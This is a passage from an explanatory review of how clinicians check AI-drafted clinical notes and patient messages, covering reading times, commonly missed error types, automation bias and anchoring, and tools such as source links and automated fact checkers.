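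In the group that got drafts first, median reading time rose by only five seconds, from 26 to 31. At the reading speed assumed in the Melbourne study, five seconds is enough to read about 20 words, and one of the San Diego drafts had 103. The typical physician therefore can't have read a long draft closely before deciding whether to use it, though physicians may have read more of a draft after opening it, and they probably ignored the drafts for many messages.

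Doctors in Groningen spent a median of 53 seconds before starting a reply that kept a substantial part of the AI draft, compared with 34 seconds before starting one from scratch. The extra 19 seconds would be slightly more than enough to read a typical draft of about 50 words once. Writing the reply then took 14 seconds less, so the total time was about the same.

The New York study found a small time saving, with a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. But clinicians chose which drafts to use, and they may have used them for easier messages that would have taken less time anyway. The saving also excludes the time they spent reading drafts they rejected. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate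 that reading both the patient's message and the draft takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. If the message took 20 seconds to read, reading both would take 47 seconds.

None of these times shows what the clinician was looking at. A clinician could spend an extra 20 seconds checking the medication list or answering a colleague's question. The San Diego study measured time from an access log, which records what users do in the health record and when. Such a log might also show whether a physician opened the medication list before sending a reply about medication, which would be better evidence of checking than the total time.

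### Dartmouth's estimated edits

In 2026, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* announced an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. The release warns that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would need to write their own replies. The study didn't record any clinician editing a draft, so this warning doesn't come from a log of edits.

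*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated edits by comparing replies drafted by language models with replies that clinicians wrote independently to the same messages. The researchers used 144,000 conversations as training data and took their test messages from another 2,000. A separate model looked for each sentence of the clinician's reply in the AI draft. Anything it couldn't find counted as text the clinician would have to add, and the unmatched text in the draft counted as text to delete.

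The result is an F1 score. Precision here is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a draft makes ten points and the clinician's reply makes five, three of which are also in the draft. Precision is 3/10, recall is 3/5, and F1 is 0.4. The paper interprets such a score as a 40% reduction in editing. But that reduction is relative to deleting all ten points and then writing all five, which takes 15 edits. Editing the draft takes seven deletions and two additions, or nine edits, while starting from a blank page would take only five additions. Deleting a sentence is much quicker than writing one, so the draft might still save time, but the score can't show whether it does.

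The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26. Seegmiller and colleagues also had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. The average score was 0.24, so by this method a colleague's reply would need about as much editing as the best AI draft. Most of the predicted edits must therefore reflect differences in what clinicians choose to say, and a low score is not a sign that a draft contains errors.

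The study is more useful for showing what drafts tend to leave out. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models without special instructions or training asked in only 2% of their drafts. The models offered a medical assessment, such as an explanation of a symptom or test result, in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies.

In one case Dartmouth describes, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI reply suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. The physician asked whether she could be pregnant. If a busy physician had sent the diet advice unedited, the edit share would have been 0%.

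## Which errors reviewers miss, and how difficulty and fluency matter

Clinicians catch some kinds of error far more often than others. In the pediatric emergency trial, doctors removed 82% of unsupported additions but corrected only 27% of wrongly expanded abbreviations. When physicians reviewed dictated notes, errors in drug names and doses fell by 60%, but errors in examination findings didn't fall at all. The many proposed explanations include how plausible the error looks, how hard the case is and how well the draft reads, but researchers have tested only a few on clinical drafts.

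### Plausible substitutions

A substitution error replaces the right word with a wrong one, and the sentence still makes sense. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from UC San Diego, where ten physicians tried a tool that summarizes patients' charts. A cardiology note recorded severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, but the summary called it moderate. "Moderate" looks plausible, so a physician could find the error only by knowing the patient or reading the cardiology note.

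Unsupported additions can be easier to notice than substitutions, because a doctor may be surprised to read about a splint that nobody applied. But many additions are just as plausible as substitutions. Draper and colleagues warn that AI scribes can insert diagnoses or symptoms that fit the case but that nobody discussed. The large gap in the pediatric trial may therefore come from how surprising those particular additions were. The trial is direct evidence that catch rates differ by type of error, but the explanation that plausibility causes the difference is an inference, because nobody rated how plausible each error looked.

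Clinicians seem to pay particular attention to drugs. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analyzed comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco sent about an AI scribe. Medication errors were the largest group, with 72 of 390 safety-related comments (18.5%). At UC Irvine, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* lists doses, names and test details among the things clinicians often revise. Neither result shows what share of errors clinicians catch, because frequent corrections could mean that the scribe often gets drugs wrong. The San Francisco comments also came from only 55 of 470 physicians, one of whom sent 151 of the 467 comments.

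### Omissions

Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that omissions are hard to detect because a note doesn't show what it leaves out. Kahl and colleagues also write that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations. Neither team measured this, but there is good reason to expect it. A clinician can look for false statements by checking each sentence of the draft, but looking for omissions means going through the source record and checking that each important fact appears in the draft. In the mock consultations that Asgari and colleagues studied, the average transcript had almost four times as many sentences as the note, so a thorough search for omissions would cover far more text.

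A doctor who saw the patient can check a note for omissions by remembering what mattered, but a clinician who has never met the patient can't. Treating doctors clearly do notice omissions, since the emergency doctors in Melbourne put back nearly three details per note that the scribe had left out.

In the few studies that measured it, clinicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, or slightly less often. In the planted-error test of portal messages, physicians missed the two omissions about as often as the two inaccuracies. The radiologists tested by Shen and colleagues caught somewhat fewer omissions than left–right confusions. In *CARE* (2026), a study of software that flags errors in medical summaries, three clinicians reviewed summaries against their sources. Fox and colleagues report that clinicians with the source beside them found 50.4% of omissions. The clinicians highlighted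 about 33 items per review, which suggests that they were searching hard, so clinicians in ordinary practice would probably find fewer omissions.

This is direct evidence that reviewers miss many omissions, but it doesn't settle whether omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because the only test on AI-drafted messages had two omissions and two false statements. Omissions are a much clearer weakness for AI reviewers, since those tested by Fox and colleagues did little better than chance on them.

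Physicians' own reports don't settle whether they overlook omissions more often than other errors either. At UC San Diego, their comments about missing information outnumbered those about hallucinations by 46 to 5. Physicians may notice omissions as readily as other errors, or the summaries may have left out so much that physicians overlooked many more omissions than they reported, since the tool could take in only a limited amount of text at once.

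Clinicians also disagree about what counts as a meaningful omission. In *OmitEHR* (2026), a study of software that searches for omissions, two clinicians independently judged 250 facts that might be missing from 25 AI-written hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of the facts (56.4%) meaningful omissions, but both agreed on only 71 (28.4%). Some apparent misses may therefore be differences of opinion. Still, 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one omission that both clinicians considered meaningful.

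A fact can also be missing from one part of a note but appear in another. For example, the examination section might leave out a finding that the doctor's conclusion still mentions. A reader who sees it in the conclusion may assume that the details are in the examination section. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often people notice this kind of omission.

### Errors that need knowledge and errors that need attention

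Clinicians can miss an error because they lack the knowledge to recognize it or because they don't read closely enough. More training might help with a lack of knowledge, but clinicians who skim need more time or a reason to read closely.

In the planted-error test, physicians missed all four errors at similar rates, which suggests that many misses are lapses of attention. Spotting a misspelled drug name takes no clinical reasoning, so if knowledge were the main limit, physicians should have caught the misspelling much more often than the missed emergencies. The warning signs of diabetic ketoacidosis are also standard medical knowledge. However, four errors are too few to show a trend, and some physicians may have seen the misspelling and thought it harmless.

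Radiologists made similar lapses even when their only task was to find errors. Two residents in Shen and colleagues' test caught 39% and 28% of the left–right confusions, while an AI model caught 94%. Residents know left from right, so they probably missed these errors because they didn't read closely enough. A lack of knowledge may explain other results, such as why the *MEDEC* doctor was much better at flagging wrong drugs than wrong disease-causing organisms.

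Researchers could separate the two causes by returning to each missed error after the test, pointing to the sentence, and asking whether it is correct. Physicians who then corrected the error must have already had the knowledge to catch it. For an omission, such as missing advice to go to the emergency room, researchers could ask what the patient should do next and see whether the physician mentions it.

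### Seniority and complex cases

Experienced clinicians generally catch more errors, and the evidence for this is fairly consistent. Senior radiologists did best in both tests of radiology reports, and of the six Korean emergency physicians, only the least experienced left an invented splint in the discharge note. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites research in which non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong AI output more often than others.

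Reviewers may need a lot of experience before it does much to protect them from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram experiment, wrong advice cut the share of cases that moderately experienced readers rated correctly from 81.3% to 24.8%. These readers did little better than inexperienced ones and far worse than very experienced ones.

There is less evidence on case complexity. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* compared the Korean physicians' notes for simple cases with those for cases that involved other specialists. In the simple cases, raters found the edited drafts more useful than the unedited drafts or the handwritten notes. In the cases that involved other specialists, raters found the unedited drafts the most useful, so the physicians' edits had made the drafts less useful.

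The physicians didn't spend much longer on the complicated drafts. They spent a median of 33 seconds on cases without a specialist, 30 seconds on cases with one and 38.5 seconds on cases with several. Busy reviewers may give complicated drafts little extra time, although there is more to check. This is only indirect evidence about errors, because usefulness ratings depend on much more than whether the physician caught a mistake.

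*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. If that applies to clinical notes and messages, clinicians should miss more errors in drafts for patients with long records. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving reviewers the same error with a short chart and with a long one.

### Fluency

Language models write smooth, confident sentences whether or not the content is right. A garbled phrase in a colleague's note may prompt the reader to check the facts around it, but AI drafts rarely contain such phrases, so their readers may check less.

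It is plausible that fluent writing makes clinicians miss errors in drafts, but this is an inference. No experiment on clinical drafts seems to have varied the polish, length or confidence of the text while keeping the error the same. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, another review, attributes similar warnings to viewpoint articles and surveys.

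Fluency may not be the main reason reviewers miss errors. If physicians can sign dictated notes that still have the transcriptionist's question marks around a missing word, they may miss errors even when the prose is unpolished.

Experiments on how AI presents medical advice come somewhat closer to testing the effect of fluent writing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares formats for the explanations a model gives physicians in radiology. But changing the format usually changes the information too, so such a comparison can't isolate that effect.

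In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied citations, which can make an answer more persuasive. For each of 16 questions, 46 dermatology physicians and trainees gave an answer, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

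When the AI system was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92.0%) if they judged that no source supported the AI's answer. They kept it in only 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) if they thought at least one source did.

The gap is large, but the researchers didn't randomly assign supportive or unsupportive sources to the wrong answers. Wrong answers that seem supported may come from harder questions or be closer to the truth. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may also have judged its sources more generously, although the researchers told them to rate the two separately. The result is therefore indirect evidence that persuasive presentation makes wrong output harder to reject.

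Researchers could test the effect of fluency fairly easily. They could write a polished and a rough version of each faulty draft with the same facts, randomly assign physicians to one version, and compare the catch rates. They could test the effects of length and of how confident the drafts sound in the same way.

### Deliberately wrong advice

Automation bias is the most studied explanation for missed machine errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes an influential account by Parasuraman and Manzey, who reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and attributed the bias to how people divide limited attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to a machine that usually works, and accepts its output without checking it independently.

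A busy clinic has the conditions for automation bias, but the bias may also occur without a heavy workload. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites studies that found it even when people had only one task.

The best experimental evidence involving language models comes from a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Physicians had 75 minutes for six cases, and one group received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of them.

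| Average result over six cases | Error-free suggestions | Errors in three suggestions | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−8.3 to −19.7) |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−10.0 to −26.6) |

These averages include three cases in which both groups saw correct suggestions. If the errors had no effect on those cases, the whole difference came from the other three. The unadjusted drop in correct diagnoses in those other three would be about 29 points (twice 14.4), and physicians would have ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the faulty cases.

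NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT's suggestions. If the errors affected only those who did, the drop among them would be about 41 points (29/0.7), and they would have been right about half the time. The physicians' AI training had covered how to evaluate output critically, so this kind of training doesn't remove the problem.

The trial had no group without AI suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did include an unaided baseline. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

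Similar errors have reached real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article about AI in infectious disease care, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. They caught the other three-quarters, a much higher share than in the planted-error test of portal messages. One reason may be that an electrocardiogram comes with a single diagnosis and the tracing needed to check it, while a drafted message can contain a dozen statements that have to be checked against different sources.

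All of this is direct evidence that wrong machine advice leads clinicians to make wrong decisions, but only indirect evidence about how they review drafts. A physician making a diagnosis has to think about the case before or while reading the advice, whereas one editing a draft can approve it without forming an independent view.

### Anchoring on the draft

Clinicians might accept wrong text no matter who wrote it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labeled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice made physicians significantly less accurate whether or not it was labeled as AI-generated. This looks more like anchoring than trust in machines. People who anchor start from whatever they are given and adjust it too little.

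The simulation with invented cancer patients mentioned earlier, an early study of AI-drafted replies, fits this explanation. Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, announced the results in 2024. Six radiation oncologists first answered patients' questions by hand and later edited replies drafted by GPT-4. They judged 82.1% of the drafts safe and 58.3% acceptable to send without editing. But 7.1% could have put the patient at risk if sent unedited, including 0.6% that could have led to death. The most common reason was that the draft didn't urgently tell the patient to get immediate care.

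The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies the oncologists wrote themselves. GPT-4 tended to explain more and give fewer direct instructions than the oncologists, who often kept its explanations. The oncologists didn't know whether a person or GPT-4 had written the drafts, and in 31% of cases they took GPT-4's text for a person's. Trust in AI therefore can't fully explain why they kept so much of it.

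In the Korean discharge study, physicians' edited notes were closer on average to the AI drafts than to the notes the same physicians had written by hand in an earlier session. On a scale from 0 to 1 for shared word sequences, the edited notes averaged 0.83 against the drafts and 0.69 against the handwritten notes. For one of the six physicians, the edited notes were slightly closer to the handwritten ones (0.59) than to the drafts (0.54). On a scale for similarity of meaning, the averages were 0.97 for the drafts and 0.93 for the handwritten notes, so most of the difference was in wording.

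Clinicians can reasonably keep a draft's wording. Doing so saves time, and the oncologists may have kept GPT-4's explanations because they were good. Anchoring becomes dangerous when a clinician leaves out something important that they would have included in their own text. The Korean researchers could have tested for this, because physicians' handwritten notes often included facts that the drafts left out. If those facts were also missing from the same physicians' edited notes, the draft probably caused the omission. Without that comparison, the evidence that anchoring causes errors in clinical drafts is still indirect.

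### Declining vigilance and rare errors

Reviewers may also miss more errors as a session goes on, because vigilance declines during long, monotonous tasks. They may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they stay fully alert, because someone who expects a draft to be correct needs stronger evidence before objecting.

A simple model from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling real signals from noise, shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a reviewer feels some level of suspicion about every draft. For correct drafts, suspicion varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For faulty drafts, it varies by the same amount around a higher average, *d*. The reviewer objects when suspicion passes a threshold *t*. If a share *p* of the drafts are faulty, the threshold that gives the fewest mistakes overall is

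*t* = *d*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d*

where ln is the natural logarithm. One of the *MEDEC* doctors flagged about 80% of faulty texts and 20% of correct ones when half were faulty, which corresponds to a *d* of about 1.68. The table shows what this reviewer would do at other error rates with the same skill and the best threshold for each.

| Share of drafts with an error | Best threshold | Faulty drafts caught | Correct drafts flagged |
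|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 | 80% | 20% |
| 10% | 2.15 | 32% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 3.15 | 7% | 0.1% |

The catch rate falls from 80% to 7% even though the reviewer is no less skilled or attentive. In the model, a missed error and a needless objection are equally bad, but clinicians presumably care more about a wrong dose than a wasted minute. If a miss were nine times as bad, the best threshold at a 10% error rate would return to 0.84 and the catch rate to 80%. A hospital could therefore influence the catch rate by changing how seriously clinicians take a missed error or how much of their time a needless check takes.

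No study described here measured either effect on clinical drafts. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions to build readers' trust, but every reader saw them, so the experiment can't show whether those suggestions made later errors harder to catch. AHRQ, a US agency, warned about declining vigilance in a brief based largely on research about other kinds of automation. Researchers could test vigilance directly by planting the same errors early and late in a session.

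### How better models affect the errors that remain

If rarer errors are harder to catch, a better model could lower the catch rate. Patients may still be safer, because what matters to them is how many errors remain. With *E* again for the number of draft errors and *c* for the catch rate, suppose that an improved model changes them to *E*′ and *c*′. Ignoring any errors that clinicians add, fewer will remain if

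(1 − *c*′)/(1 − *c*) < *E*/*E*′

In other words, the miss rate has to grow by a smaller factor than the number of draft errors shrinks. These invented figures are for 1,000 drafts:

| Model and reviewers | Errors in drafts | Catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| Half the errors, less careful review | 100 | 40% | 60 |
| Half the errors, very careless review | 100 | 10% | 90 |
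| A quarter of the errors, no review | 50 | 0% | 50 |

If reviewers originally miss 40% of errors, halving the number of errors in drafts leaves fewer after review as long as the miss rate stays below 80%. Cutting draft errors to a quarter leaves fewer even if nobody checks the drafts.

A better model is certain to reduce the number of errors left after review if it cuts draft errors by a larger share than reviewers now catch. Physicians caught about a third of errors in the planted-error test. At that rate, a model that makes 40% fewer errors would leave fewer in the sent messages even if physicians stopped checking. If reviewers catch 90%, the model would need to make over 90% fewer errors to guarantee a reduction. A better model is therefore most likely to increase the number of errors left after review where clinicians now check drafts well.

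The catch rate can also fall because the remaining errors are harder to spot. In a hypothetical set of 100 draft errors, 60 are obvious and clinicians catch 90% of them, while 40 are subtle and clinicians catch 20%. They catch 62 errors and miss 38. If an improved model makes only ten of the obvious errors but all 40 subtle ones, equally careful clinicians catch 17 of 50, and the catch rate drops from 62% to 34%. The drafts have half as many errors, but the signed documents have only 13% fewer (33 instead of 38).

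Clinicians may also use drafts more often as the drafts improve. Suppose clinicians answer 10,000 messages and use drafts for 20% of them, with 80 errors per 1,000 drafts left after review, or 160 errors in total. If a better model cuts the rate to 60 per 1,000 but clinicians now use drafts for 60% of their replies, 360 errors will reach patients. The change could still be an improvement, depending on how many errors clinicians would have made writing the extra 4,000 replies themselves.

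## Ways to make review catch more errors

A hospital can also try to catch more errors by changing how clinicians check drafts. Most studies of such changes have measured whether clinicians like them or how well software finds errors on its own. Of the changes described here, only the flags in *CARE* have been tested by comparing how many draft errors clinicians find with and without them, and the result was inconclusive.

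Extra checking also takes time, and AI drafts may not save any to make up for it. In a pilot in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI drafts and rated them about as good as their own writing, but didn't report saving much time. The paper attributes this to physicians having to verify all of the text because they remained responsible for it.

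### Judging before reading the draft

Clinicians who decide what a note should contain before they open the draft have something to compare it with, and may be less likely to anchor on it. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (2026) describes a trial of this approach at Yale School of Medicine. All 104 first-year students examined an actor playing a patient and wrote their own notes. Then 47 volunteers received an AI scribe's note on the same visit and could use it to revise theirs. Senior students scored both versions on ten elements without knowing which was which.

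Scores changed little on nine of the ten elements but fell on the chief complaint, the patient's main reason for the visit. Of the 47 revised notes, 16 were fully acceptable on this element, down from 21, and seven were unacceptable, up from three. Full marks required the duration of the symptoms, which only eight of the AI notes gave in that section. Some students may therefore have dropped a correct duration to match the AI's shorter wording. But even if the AI notes had no effect, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent comparisons would reach this level of significance (P = .05).

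The researchers suggest that writing first may have protected the students' reasoning. The trial can't confirm this, because no group saw the AI note first. It also measured note quality, not how many AI errors the students caught.

Clinicians who form a judgment first may still abandon it. Chanda and colleagues tested dermatology physicians who also answered first. When the physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they abandoned their answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%).

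Writing a full note first would cancel any time the draft saves. Clinicians could instead jot down only the diagnosis, the plan and any fact that must appear. For a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, jotting down "emergency room today" would be enough to make a draft about a stomach bug look wrong. Neither study tested this shorter version.

### Links from each statement to its source

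Source links help clinicians look up a doubtful statement faster. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a tool that opens the original clinical note and highlights the closest match when a user clicks a sentence in a summary. In the invented blood pressure note, a link from "10 mg" to the medication list would expose the wrong dose, and "Denies chest pain" would have no good match. But the draft leaves out the patient's dizziness, so there would be nothing to click, and the clinician would catch the omission only by noticing it while reading the source.

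The 46 medical students and doctors who tried the tool gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. The researchers had no comparison group and didn't measure whether the participants caught errors. One author works for Abstractive Health, which develops AI summaries.

Participants liked being able to check only the statements that seemed important or unexpected, but plausible errors could go unchecked that way. Clicking every sentence would take too long. At five seconds per sentence, it would take almost two and a half minutes for a 29-sentence note.

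Links can also give false reassurance. The tool labels a sentence "verified" if its similarity to a source sentence is at least 0.70. "Moderate aortic stenosis" would probably pass when the source says "severe", because the sentences are otherwise the same. The data from Chanda and colleagues show a similar problem with citations. The AI system gave 24 wrong answers to the 192 questions that three physicians rated. For 11 of those wrong answers, most of the physicians thought at least one source supported the answer.

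NYU Langone added source links after Small and colleagues found more errors in edited AI summaries than in edited human ones. Every fact in a summary now links to the original note, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. The article reports no results for the links. The hospital also planned a randomized trial of how the summaries affect note quality and charting time.

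Clinicians' enthusiasm is a poor substitute for such results. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians showed no statistically significant gain in speed when they had AI summaries to help them answer questions about patients' charts. All of them still said they were likely to use the summaries, and 87.5% said the tool would make them faster.

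### Software that checks each statement

Software can check a draft's statements against the patient's record before a clinician opens the draft. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for hospital-course summaries. A language model splits the summary into short statements, searches the patient's notes for relevant facts, and labels each statement supported, not supported or not addressed. In one example, the checker caught an error that a busy reader could easily miss. The summary attributed a patient's breathing tube to worsening septic shock, but the notes showed that doctors had inserted it for procedures.

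The team tested the checker on 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians labeling each statement. It agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict on up to 92.7% of statements, or 93.2% in the later published version, according to HLTH (2026). The highest agreement among the clinicians was 88.5%.

The 93.2% doesn't measure the share of errors the checker caught. If 90% of statements are supported, a checker that approves everything will be right 90% of the time. The clinicians also often disagreed about which statements were wrong. When at least one of them labeled a statement "not supported", their agreement was only 31% to 34%, which is close to chance. Selecting statements that someone objected to is bound to lower agreement, but there was often no clear right answer to judge the checker against.

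Such software could save time. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on the labels, or about 2.4 minutes per judgment. At that rate, checking all 30 statements in the example summary would take 73 minutes, while checking only the three that the software flagged would take seven. But Chung and colleagues didn't test whether clinicians correct more errors when they can see the software's verdicts.

*CARE* comes closest to such a test. Its software flags summary sentences that seem unsupported and source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 summaries, with the flags shown on a randomly chosen subset.

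| Average result | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or flagged by the software | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Unsupported sentences removed or rewritten | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The paper's main result is the rise to 79.0%, but that figure counts omissions the software flagged even if the clinician ignored them. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose by ten percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.08). When an AI model rechecked 70 of the edited summaries, editing had reduced omissions about equally with and without flags. Clinicians also changed flagged unsupported sentences no more often than unflagged ones (51% against 58%), so the flags probably don't explain the rise from 47% to 56%.

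The study had only three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, so it could have missed a real benefit. The flags may also have been too unreliable to help much. Each review had about 25 omission flags, and fewer than one in five marked a real omission by the study's standard. For long documents, a later version of the software had to flag 62% to 72% of the source sentences to keep missed omissions within its target, so a clinician who read every flagged sentence would reread most of the chart.

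### Why automated checkers overlook omissions

A checker that examines only the statements in a draft can't find what is missing. Simply asking a language model whether anything is missing doesn't solve the problem, as Fox and colleagues showed in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They gave AI reviewers 495 pairs of notes with their transcripts. One note in each pair was complete and the other had a single planted error. When the error was added or altered text, eight basic reviewer designs scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, with ties counted as half. When the error was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

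In practice, a reviewer sees one note at a time, with no complete version for comparison. When given single notes, the design that did best on pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes. Other designs flagged about 40% of notes with omissions, but also 32% of complete ones. Rewording the instructions, combining eight answers and having software optimize the prompt all failed to make the reviewers usable.

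The researchers' explanation is that an invented sentence gives the model something to compare with the transcript, while an omission gives it nothing. Their remedy is to have a model list the important facts in the transcript and then check whether each one is in the note. They tested two versions:

- A series of separate steps, in which the model lists the facts without seeing the note, caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes.
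- A single prompt with similar instructions caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost per note.

If 15% of notes have an omission, about the rate in the same team's census of scribe notes, the single prompt would correctly flag about 55 of every 1,000 notes and wrongly flag about 53, so about half of its warnings would be false. Both versions also did poorly when the missing fact was repeated elsewhere in the note, and both needed new thresholds for notes from real scribes.

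Even a weak checker could help if clinicians kept looking for omissions themselves. If clinicians catch a share *c* of omissions, the software independently flags a share *k*, and clinicians act on every correct flag, the combined catch rate is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*k*

With *c* at 50% and *k* at 36.9%, the total is 68%. But clinicians who trust the software may search less. If their own catch rate fell to 21%, the total would drop to 50%, the same as without the software. The clinicians in *CARE* didn't seem to search less, but they were taking part in a study and spent 11 minutes on each review.

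Specific questions also help software find text in the wrong section of a note, such as a treatment plan in the patient's history. Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) report in *Objectify, Don't Delete* that one broad question about misplaced text found every planted error but also flagged 70% of unaltered notes. Asking about one pair of sections at a time raised the difference between the detection and false alarm rates from 0.30 to 0.72, but the gain shrank to between 0.19 and 0.26 when both approaches had equally careful prompts. On notes from real visits, the specific questions found 13% of the misplaced text that clinicians had marked. The researchers work for Suki AI, which sells an AI scribe.

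Clinicians could also write the list of facts. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians named the key facts for each case, and several AI models voted on whether a summary included them. The models' agreement with a panel of seven physicians was 0.81, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. A doctor could name such facts before opening a draft, and an automated check could then look for them in it. The paper tested the method for evaluating summaries, not for helping clinicians review them.

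### Asking the clinician short questions

Software can also ask the doctor about possible gaps in a note. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts a note, asks one question of up to 20 words, and updates the note with an answer of up to five words. For example, if a patient's words about how long their chest pain had lasted were unintelligible, the system could ask the doctor.

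A team at Amazon had a language model examine the facts missing from draft notes from 3,000 real primary care visits. Only 15% were in the transcript but dropped from the draft, while 33% were only in the patient's chart and 32% were things like examination findings that nobody had said aloud. A checker that relies on the transcript couldn't find most of the missing facts, but the researchers estimate that a clinician could supply about 47% of them by answering short questions.

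The gains on the real visits were small. The drafts contained 46.9% of the facts in the reference notes before any questions, 48.2% after one question and 48.8% after up to five. The system therefore recovered less than a tenth of what the researchers thought clinicians could supply. It did better on transcripts that the team had deliberately made vague, where completeness rose from 67.7% to 74.0% in one set.

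A language model answered the questions in place of a clinician and could see the reference note, so a busy doctor relying on memory would probably do worse. About 8% of the exchanges about notes made the draft less complete. Often the question was redundant, or the system rewrote the text even though the answer added nothing.

The researchers didn't measure how long answering would take. Simple recall questions produced nearly all the benefit for notes, so the burden might be small. A question has an advantage over a general request to review the draft, because the clinician can't answer it by skimming. But a clinician who has answered five questions may assume the rest of the note is complete.

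### Checking the riskiest parts first

A clinician with only a minute could check medications first, then allergies, diagnoses and examination findings. Missing or wrong allergy and medication information was the largest group of failures in the census by Fox and colleagues, which supports starting there. Examination findings are worth checking because two of the three scribes invented physical examinations for telephone calls. Physicians also corrected few or no errors in diagnoses and examination findings in dictated notes.

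The check works best if the clinician starts from the source rather than the draft. A clinician who reads down the chart's medication list and looks for each drug in the note can catch a missing drug as well as a wrong dose. The same approach helped the AI reviewers find omissions. If the clinician would have read the note anyway, the only extra time may be for opening the lists.

The clinician may then skim everything else. In the blood pressure note, a doctor checking in this order would find the wrong dose but might miss the invented denial of chest pain, the misattributed remark and the omission of dizziness.

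Suppose 40 of 100 draft errors are in the priority sections, and an ordinary read catches half of all errors. If directed checking catches 80% of the 40 but only 20% of the other 60, the total caught falls from 50 to 44. To break even, the clinician would have to catch at least 30% of the errors outside the priority sections. A hospital might accept a lower total if the extra errors caught were the most dangerous ones. None of the studies described here compared directed checking with ordinary reading.

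### Training, warnings, shorter drafts and second readers

None of the studies described here measured how training, warnings, shorter drafts or a second reader affects the catch rate for AI drafts. The available evidence is indirect:

- **Training.** All the physicians in the Pakistani trial of wrong AI suggestions had taken the same course, so the trial can't show whether training helped.
- **Warnings.** A reminder that a draft may contain errors takes seconds to read, but clinicians may soon ignore one that appears on every draft. It could also lead them to change more correct text.
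- **Shorter drafts.** Halving a 168-word draft would save about 20 seconds of reading and leave fewer statements to check. But it could also cause omissions. At Yale, 37 of the 47 students said the AI note was more concise than theirs, and 26 said it left out important details.
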